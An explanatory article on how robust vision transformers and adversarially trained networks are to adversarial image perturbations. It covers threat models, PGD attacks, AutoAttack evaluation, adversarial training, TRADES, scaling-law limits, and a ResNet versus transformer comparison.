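# How robust vision transformers and adversarially trained networks are to manipulated images

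## Manipulated images and how robustness to them is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic using constants (the weights) learned from labelled pictures. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a tiny change to a picture, often too small for a person to see, can make such a network give the wrong label. An adversarial example is an image altered on purpose in this way, which a person would still label correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that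 an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a well-known network of the time, relabelled it "gibbon" (a result repeated in the survey *Adversarial Training* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

Robustness is the degree to which a classifier still labels images correctly after such changes. Vision transformers have a reputation for robustness, as do adversarially trained networks, which are trained on attacked images.

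"Manipulated image" also commonly means a picture generated or edited to fool people, such as a swapped face or a photograph of an event that never took place. A good fake may be detectable only by a machine. Most of the evidence on transformers and adversarial training, like the definitions below, concerns adversarial examples, which fool the machine but not a person looking at them. The two kinds are related because a detector of fake images is itself a classifier, so a forger can attack it like any other.

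### From pixels to a label

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across a picture. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacks a CNN small enough to follow by hand. Its input is a grey 28×28 picture of a piece of clothing. The first layer has 32 filters, each a 3×3 grid of weights. At every position, a filter multiplies the nine pixel values under it by its nine weights and adds up the products, so one picture becomes 32 maps of 28×28 numbers. The network then sets negative numbers to zero and keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block, which shrinks the maps to 14×14. A second layer repeats these steps with 64 filters, leaving 64 maps of 7×7, or 3,136 numbers in all. The last layer takes ten weighted sums of these numbers, one for each type of clothing. These raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up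 to one, and the label is the class with the highest probability. ResNet and ConvNeXt are much deeper CNNs that use the same kind of sliding filter.

A vision transformer (ViT) first splits an image into square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) uses patches of P×P pixels, so an image of H×W pixels gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224×224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196, each a list of 768 numbers (16×16 pixels times three colour values). A learned matrix maps each list to a vector of fixed length, and the ViT adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patch vectors. The vectors then pass through a series of layers (12 in the "Base" model). In each layer, self-attention adds to every vector a weighted mix of information from all the vectors, with weights that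 depend on the vectors themselves. A patch in one corner can therefore affect a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer on. A small two-layer network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the ViT computes the class scores from the class token's vector alone.

The CNN therefore has some built-in assumptions about images, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn most of this from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs without strong regularization on ImageNet (a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), the ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. The gap closed only with training sets of 14 to 300 million images. This complicates comparing the robustness of the two designs, since an off-the-shelf ViT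 may differ from a CNN in its training data as well as its architecture.

### What the attacker may change

To test whether a network resists attacks, researchers must first specify which attacks they mean, using a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want the model to produce any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack), which is harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model that withstands untargeted attacks also withstands targeted ones, so researchers should test defences against untargeted attacks.

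Capability usually means a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change that the attacker may make. Measuring the size of a change takes a norm. If δ is the list of differences between the altered and the original image, with n entries, then the p-norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the ℓp norm is the sum of the absolute changes, which *IWA* (2021), a paper on white-box attacks, lists among its distance measures. With p = 2, it is the Euclidean length of the change. The ℓ∞ norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel, as long as no value changes much. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

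The usual figures come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main leaderboard. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, *RobustBench* sets ε to 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, and to 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. A limit of 4/255 means four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. These limits are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters what the picture shows.

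Real attackers don't have to stay within a norm budget, and can rotate an image, recolour it or put a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a highly limited model of real threats, but defend them by arguing that a network that fails under a small ℓ∞ change will almost certainly fail under something more realistic too. Passing a norm-budget test, however, doesn't show that a network is safe in use.

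### Why small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see with a linear score, meaning a plain weighted sum of the pixel values. A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The attacker wants to push the score up, so she adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one. Each value then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the whole score rises by

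$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

Take ε = 4/255, about 0.0157, and weights that average 0.001 in size. The sum of absolute weights is about 150.5 and the score rises by about 2.4. If that score is one of the logits and the others stay put, the odds of its class against any other go up more than tenfold. (A real image gives somewhat less, because values that are already fully black or fully bright cannot move further.)

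Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.001, choosing each sign by coin flip typically moves the score by about 0.006, roughly 390 times less than the deliberately chosen signs do. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise also gave little protection. Their network trained on handwritten digits with added noise misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for one trained without noise.

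The same change has an ℓ∞ size of 4/255 but an ℓ2 length of ε√n, or about 6.1. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Robustness figures measured under different norms are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and test images.

Researchers disagree about how well the linear explanation applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it explains adversarial examples in general, and Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that this appeared to be true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the underlying assumption that a network behaves linearly in the region around an input, and the results contradicted it. The original and altered images lay in different linear regions, and the network was more non-linear in the direction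 of the attack than in a random direction. The example above shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain what happens inside a ResNet.

### Projected gradient descent

For a deep network the attacker replaces the fixed weights with the gradient, which tells her, for each pixel value, whether raising it slightly would make the network's error larger or smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε in that direction, which is the fast gradient sign method. Because the gradient changes along the way, several small steps with a fresh gradient each time work better. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work:

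$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The loss $L$ grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only the direction for each value, up or down, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of changes within the budget. After each step, the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range, and every value must also stay between 0 and 1. This is the ℓ∞ version; in the ℓ2 version, the attacker follows the gradient itself, scaled to unit length.

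The attack normally starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful evaluator runs it several times and keeps the worst result for the network. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this to suggest that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but they did not rule out isolated points with higher loss.

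Durgule's small clothing classifier shows how strong PGD can be. After ordinary training, it labels 91.6% of test images correctly, but under 20 steps of PGD with three restarts and ε = 0.1, it labels none of the 10,000 correctly. The zero is less surprising given that this budget is about six times the ImageNet one and the images are much smaller. A robustness figure means little without its budget, because accuracy can fall sharply as the budget grows. A second copy, which Durgule trained on images attacked at ε = 0.1, kept 73.0% accuracy at that budget but only 8.4% at ε = 0.2.

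### What the attacker knows

PGD requires access to the model to compute gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but may be able to submit images and see the resulting labels or probabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming white-box access, based on the cryptographic principle that a defence should hold up even when everyone knows how it works. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not vice versa.

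An attacker without white-box access to a model commonly uses a transfer attack. She trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it and tries them on the real target, as *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes. This works because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), adversarial examples from substitutes that needed only 800 queries to the target made a classifier hosted by Amazon mislabel 96.2% of attacked images, and one hosted by Google 88.9%. The task was handwritten digits, the perturbation budget was very large at 0.3, and Amazon's model was a simple logistic regression, so the results are better evidence that the attack is feasible than of how a modern network would fare. Mądry and colleagues treat transfer attacks as weaker than white-box attacks, and a model's score against them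 should normally be higher than its white-box score.

### Two accuracies and an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack within a specified budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects both for 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. The same architectures with ordinary training average 8.5 percentage points higher on clean images, a difference that papers on robust models rarely report with their results.

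Robust accuracy also differs from accuracy under common corruptions such as blur, fog or compression. Nobody optimises these corruptions against the model, and evaluators average accuracy over them. This average can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

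What one would like to know is the accuracy under the worst possible attack: the share of images that the model gets right for every change within the budget. Call it $R$. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, which in practice puts it out of reach for any network of useful size. Evaluators therefore run some attack $A$ and count the survivors. If the attack turns up a change that flips the label, the image is certainly not robust. If it turns up nothing, the image counts as a survivor, although a damaging change may exist that the attack missed. Every truly robust image is among the survivors, but some survivors may not be robust, and so

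$$R \le R_A \le \text{clean accuracy}$$

The second inequality holds because "no change" is also within the budget. Suppose a network still classifies 60 of 100 images correctly after PGD, and a second attack causes errors on 15 of those 60. The number of correctly classified images falls to 45, and further attacks cannot raise it. Evaluators therefore combine attacks, and the standard test, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four. Mathematical proofs of robustness give a lower bound, which is usually far below the true value.

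The gap between $R$ and $R_A$ can be very large. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of another, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images against the same defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that an attacker has to show only one way through a defence, while a defender has to show that there is none.

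An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence, with knowledge of how that defence works. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations without one "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were tuned against older defences and may fail on a new one for trivial reasons.

The most common such reason is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then moves in unhelpful directions or stalls, so $R_A$ is high even though $R$ is low. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* described the problem in 2016 and showed that adversarial examples made on a substitute model, whose gradients are intact, also fool the defended model.

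Athalye and colleagues list signs of gradient masking, results that should not occur if the attack is working. One is a single-step attack beating an attack with many steps. Another is a black-box attack beating a white-box attack, since the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. A third is robust accuracy above zero when there is no limit on the change. The attacker could then replace the whole picture, so any remaining accuracy means the attack has failed to find changes that fool the model.

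## Adversarially trained networks from 2017 to the present

In adversarial training, a network learns from images that are altered during training to fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this in 2014 with a single-step attack. Most later work builds on the version that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, which uses projected gradient descent (PGD). Their CIFAR-10 network is useful to follow because attackers have had its weights since December 2017 and have lowered its accuracy on attacked images by only a few percentage points.

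### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change every image first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the change δ, within the budget S, that gives the highest loss for image $x$ with label $y$. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: find weights for which even that loss is small on average. If the average came out close to zero, hardly any change within the budget could fool the network, whichever attack produced it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD stands in for it. The loop then runs as follows:

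1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Run K steps of PGD on each image, leaving the weights alone. For the CIFAR-10 network K was 7, the step size was 2 brightness levels out of 255, and the budget was 8.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
5. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
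6. Throw the attacked images away and start on the next batch.

The program has to make new manipulated images each time the weights change, because the old ones were designed for the previous weights.

It isn't obvious that step 5 lowers the min-max objective, since the worst change δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, the gradient at the attacked image gives a valid descent direction for the whole problem. Neither condition holds here, because the network has kinks where it sets negative numbers to zero, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues admit both points but report that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training in their experiments.

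Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so training with K steps takes about K + 1 such pairs per iteration, or eight for K = 7, compared with one in ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use 10 steps and put the computation per iteration at nine times that of ordinary training. This is a bit less than the eleven times that counting passes would suggest, probably because an attack step needs gradients for the pixels but not the weights.

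Adversarial training with less computation can fail badly. When Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step attacks and a large perturbation budget, the network learned to recognise the narrow set of images that such an attack produces. It did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered. On handwritten digits, small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training put every image in the same class after PGD training. For CIFAR-10, they therefore made the layers of a ResNet ten times wider.

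### What the CIFAR-10 network scored

With ordinary training the wide ResNet labels 95.2% of the test images correctly. After adversarial training the clean accuracy is 87.3%, and Mądry and colleagues reported these results under attack, all with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Attacker's access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | white-box | 50.0% |
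| PGD, 20 steps | white-box | 45.8% |
| 30 steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss | white-box | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a second adversarially trained copy | transfer | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a normally trained copy | transfer | 86.0% |

Attacks with more steps lower accuracy further, and white-box attacks lower it more than transfer attacks, as expected when gradients guide the attack properly. In the last row, adversarial examples made on an ordinary network lower this network's accuracy by just over one percentage point. An evaluator who ran only that weak test would have reported 86% robust accuracy for a network whose true figure is at most 45.8%.

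The team also ran a public contest. According to the contest page, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), they kept one set of weights secret for black-box attacks, then released it on 10 December 2017 and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues measured the defence's accuracy under attack at 47% in 2018. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on it and got 44.04%, against a previously reported 47.04%. (Their copy has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, so it is probably not quite the network in the 2017 table.) This three-point drop was small compared with others in the same test, where 13 of the 49 models lost more than ten points.

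For a normally trained network of the same kind under the same attacks, the cleanest comparison is a recent one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the 2017 network, on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked every version identically:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3 |
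| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 49.46% | 46.34% | 30 |
| Adversarial, with the TRADES loss | 83.34% | 53.15% | 48.99% | 25 |

Adversarial training raises the share of attacked test images that a network classifies correctly from zero to nearly half. It also takes ten times as much computing time as ordinary training and leaves the network eleven percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one on unaltered images.

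### Why this defence held

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept their claimed scores.

The 2017 network is an ordinary ResNet trained against PGD attacks from the start. An attacker can compute working gradients because the network doesn't round or randomise its input or clean the image first. Athalye and colleagues found that gradient attacks on it succeed some of the time, as expected when gradients aren't masked, and noted that the original evaluation had already included the standard checks for masking. Because the weights were trained on PGD attacks, a better attack can gain only on the images where PGD fails.

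Adding adversarial training to a defence does not by itself make it robust. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which gradients cannot pass through. Its inventors designed a special attack for it, trained a network against seven steps of that attack, and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and robust accuracy fell to 30%. The same adversarial training gives higher robust accuracy without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network had learned to resist only a weak attacker.

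It also helped that the claim was modest. Attacks within the budget still succeed on more than half of the test images, and Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory". The claim covers only ℓ∞ changes to small images, and Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on ℓ∞ attacks alone gave limited protection against other kinds of changes.

### TRADES: accuracy and stability as separate terms

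The main change to the objective came two years later. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a simple split. An image counts as a robust error if the network mislabels it already, or if the network labels it correctly but some change within the budget flips the label:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

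The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of images that the network mislabels without an attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it labels correctly but that lie too close to a decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in the table above mislabels 16.2% of the clean images and AutoAttack flips another 37.5%, which gives a robust error of 53.7%. The ordinary network has a natural error of 5.2% and a boundary error of 94.8%, so it fails under attack almost entirely because the images it labels correctly lie too close to a boundary.

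Zhang, Xing and colleagues then give each part its own term. With two classes, labels $y = \pm 1$ and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction, their loss is

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{x'}\,\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

where $x'$ ranges over all images within the budget of $x$, and φ is a smooth function that is large for negative inputs and small for positive ones. The term on the left punishes wrong answers on clean images. The term on the right punishes any nearby image on which the score changes sign, and it makes no use of the correct label. A small λ favours stability and a large one favours clean accuracy. With many classes the usual form, as *PRBench* gives it, is

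$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the standard classification loss, and $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities. The KL divergence measures how far apart two such lists are and is zero when they are identical. The attack searches for an $x'$ that makes the divergence large. In this formula, a larger weight β means more stability. The 2017 objective has no separate term for clean images, because it trains the network only on attacked ones. TRADES lets a developer use β to choose how much clean accuracy to give up.

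Zhang, Xing and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy for TRADES, against at most about 47% for earlier defences, and their entry won a 2018 contest with some 2,000 submissions. Under AutoAttack, the published TRADES network has 53.08% robust accuracy, nine points above the 2017 network, but that gap may also reflect design and training choices other than the loss. On the same ResNet-18, the gain from TRADES over plain PGD training is 2.7 points.

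### Smooth activations, larger networks and synthetic images

Networks such as the 2017 one use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the gradient can jump when a pixel changes slightly. Many later robust networks use a smooth alternative such as SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which has no corner. The smoother gradient is meant to help the attack used during training find stronger examples and to let the weight updates follow them more closely. Zhao and colleagues list the activation function among the components that strongly affect adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues use SiLU in every network they train, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from it.

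Adversarially trained networks overfit, which means they do far better on the images they trained on than on new ones. In *PRBench*, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of about 74% on its training images and 49% on the test images, a gap of 25 points. With TRADES the gap is 16 points. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and collecting more is slow and expensive. Zhao and colleagues describe how researchers turned to diffusion models, which create pictures by removing random noise step by step, to generate more training images, and how better diffusion models then led to better robust networks.

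Bartoldson and colleagues took training on generated pictures furthest. They generated up to 100 million pictures per source, at several levels of quality, using diffusion models and related generators. They measured quality by FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, where zero is ideal. They then used TRADES with β = 5 to train networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million pictures. Better pictures gave lower loss at every level of compute.

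The results also show that a bigger network is not always more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues' baseline, a 2023 network with 267 million weights, scored 70.69% under AutoAttack, and another team had already raised this to 71.07% by modifying the architecture. Using as much computing as the baseline, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59%. Another of their networks, trained only on synthetic images, scored 71.7% on the real test set. Their largest, trained on 500 million samples with one real image for every seven synthetic ones, scored 73.71% with a clean accuracy of 93.68%, the best result on RobustBench at the time for this perturbation budget.

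Robust accuracy rose from 44% in 2017 to almost 74% in 2024, though the training loop is still recognisably the same. In a like-for-like test, TRADES accounts for a few of those thirty points. Nobody has cleanly separated the causes of the rest, but the obvious candidates are more training images and more compute.

### A projected ceiling near 90%

If data and size account for most of the progress, the natural next step is to ask how far they can go. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources:

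$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $a$ and $b$ come from the fit, and $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the pictures. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only $E$, the loss that scale cannot remove. Three different ways of fitting the law gave similar results, and it predicted the loss well on two sets of pictures left out of the fit.

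The remaining loss corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Getting near that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors by the study's estimate. The study's best network took a little over 10²¹. The ceiling is therefore an extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude, from one family of CNNs on one set of tiny pictures, and the exact figure deserves little trust. The slow improvement with added compute is a firmer finding, since it already shows in the range the study measured.

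A ceiling below 100% might be a flaw in the formula, so the researchers examined the images themselves. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 each tried to label these attacked images. The people averaged about 64% correct, 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If the people and GPT-4 had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, the people would have averaged 90.46% over the whole test set and GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

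Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced something that looked like another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. In one case, people no longer labelled a horse as a horse, although the attack had changed no pixel value by more than 8/255.

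A manipulated image that a person would no longer give its original label is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, but the benchmark still counts it as a failure. Without the 727 such images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The human figure of 90.46% is less reliable than its two decimals suggest, partly because all three participants belonged to the research team. The attack targeted the network, so the figure doesn't measure how well people resist attacks designed to fool people. It also depends on which network the attacker used. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks computed on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks computed on ordinary ones. A different network would also leave a different set of invalid images, so the human average and the projected ceiling may both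 be near 90% partly by luck. The invalid images exist regardless of that match, so 100% is the wrong target for this budget.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Every adversarially trained network described so far labels fewer clean images correctly than its normally trained counterpart. Some researchers think this is unavoidable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues credit Tsipras and colleagues with the first theoretical demonstration, which uses an artificial problem where training for robustness lowers clean accuracy. They also add a simpler demonstration of their own.

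The most accurate classifier can also be the least robust. For example, suppose the line from 0 to 1 is divided into segments of length ε, with points labelled negative in the first segment, positive in the second, and so on in alternation. A classifier that follows the segments exactly makes no mistakes on unaltered points. But moving any point by at most ε can put it in a neighbouring segment, where the classifier gives the opposite label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that ignores its input and labels every point positive is wrong half of the time, but no attack can change its output, so its robust error is only 50%.

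The mathematics is right, but the example depends on how one defines an attack. When the attacker moves a point into the next segment, the true label changes too, so the accurate classifier's answer is correct for the new position but counts as a robust error. Accuracy and robustness conflict here because the attacker's budget is as wide as the classes. If the classes were more than twice that budget apart, one classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

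The 727 invalid images suggest that about 7% of the photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set resemble the segments at the usual perturbation limit. Bartoldson and colleagues also report early signs that attacks during training produce invalid images. Training on these images teaches the network, for example, to call a picture a horse when it no longer shows one, which could plausibly harm its accuracy on clean pictures. Nobody in this line of work has measured how much of adversarial training's loss of accuracy on clean pictures comes from this.

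The other explanation is that robust networks lose accuracy because they have too little training data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with robust self-training. In this method, an ordinary, accurate network first labels a large number of unlabelled images. The robust network then trains on these as well as the original labelled images, so it has accurate guidance on many more images. On the added images, it is trained to match the ordinary network's labels, even under attack.

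Later results partly support this reply. The 2017 network lost about eight points of clean accuracy in reaching 44% robust accuracy. The best network from 2024 improves on both, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. Its clean accuracy is close to the 95.2% that the 2017 architecture reaches with ordinary training. More data has reduced the loss of clean accuracy but has not eliminated it. Ordinary networks have also improved, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, some six points above the 2024 network. Bunzel's average loss of 8.5 points on ImageNet shows that the problem persists on larger images.

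### Random perturbations

Most images that reach a classifier have been altered only by noise from a sensor or a poor connection, not by an attacker. Training against worst-case changes does not necessarily help with such noise, and *PRBench* tests whether it does. It trains 229 models with 13 methods on seven datasets and measures their probabilistic robustness, which is the chance that a correctly labelled image keeps its label when random noise changes every pixel value by up to a given amount.

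The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform random noise. The first number in each cell is the share they report, based only on images that the network labels correctly without noise. The number in brackets is that share multiplied by the clean accuracy, which approximates the share of all test images that the network labels correctly under noise.

| Training | Clean | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
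|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% (93%) | 76.2% (72%) | 47.1% (45%) |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% (93%) | 90.9% (86%) | 70.5% (66%) |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.4% (93%) | 96.2% (90%) | 85.3% (80%) |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% (84%) | 97.9% (82%) | 94.9% (80%) |

In one study, adversarial training performed best at every noise level on the study's own measure, although the network was never trained on random noise as such and its training used a perturbation budget of only about 0.03. The paper concludes that adversarial training protects against random changes as a by-product, and cautiously suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods.

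The bracketed figures count against that suggestion. At a noise level of 0.03, the ordinary network classifies about nine percentage points more of all test images correctly than the adversarially trained one, because its clean accuracy is higher. Training with Gaussian noise works better than adversarial training at 0.08 and equally well at 0.12, and it takes far less computation. The adversarially trained network does better only under stronger disturbance. With Gaussian test noise at 0.12, it classifies about 77% of all images correctly, compared with 66% for the network trained on such noise. Training on noise is therefore the better choice if mild random noise is the only concern. But networks trained on random noise have almost no resistance to deliberate attacks, with AutoAttack scores of practically zero, so protection against an attacker as well still requires adversarial training.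 These results don't show how such networks handle blur or fog, which change many neighbouring pixels together.

### The method in 2026

New proposals still build on adversarial training. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, counts it among the most effective defences and proposes a module to add to networks that have already been adversarially trained. The module changes the last layer, which normally multiplies the network's features, a long list of numbers describing the image, by one weight vector per class. Wang's version instead measures how far the features are from a typical point for each class. According to Wang's analysis, these distances usually change proportionally less when an attacker disturbs the features, but they also separate similar classes less well. The module therefore uses the original layer's predictions to place the typical points.

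That last part makes a hard choice of one class inside the network, which blocks gradients. Wang acknowledges that standard attacks would therefore overestimate the network's robustness, and designed a new test that combines AutoAttack with attacks computed on several stand-in models, including the original last layer. The reported gains depend on how good that test is. The 2017 network didn't need a special test because its gradients worked.

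## ResNet-50 against DeiT-S: a controlled comparison of a CNN and a transformer

In 2021 several research groups reported that vision transformers resist adversarial examples better than CNNs, even without adversarial training. Most of them had attacked ready-made networks, so the transformers and CNNs differed in size and training as well as design. Another study that year compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of nearly equal size and accuracy. The two were equally robust to attacks after adversarial training, but the transformer was still more robust to corrupted, stylised and otherwise unusual images.

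### The early claims for transformers

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.001 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. A small ViT kept 48.1% robust accuracy, compared with 13.2% for a variant of ResNet-50.

Shao and colleagues explain the gap by the kind of pattern each network relies on. Any perturbation is a sum of gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) and fine detail such as speckle (high frequencies). They computed PGD perturbations with a budget of 0.01 and then removed one part or the other. The fine detail lowered the ResNet's accuracy much more than the gradual changes did. With only the fine detail left, the ResNet labelled 3.3% of the images correctly and a mid-sized ViT 33.4%. With only the gradual changes left, the two were almost level, at 59.0% for the ResNet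 and 55.8% for the ViT.

But the networks also differed greatly in size and training data. The small ViT had 49 million weights and was first trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K, while the ResNet had 25 million weights and was trained only on the 1.3 million images of ordinary ImageNet. The extra images alone probably don't explain the gap, since another ResNet-50, first trained on 940 million images, scored just 8.1% in the same test.

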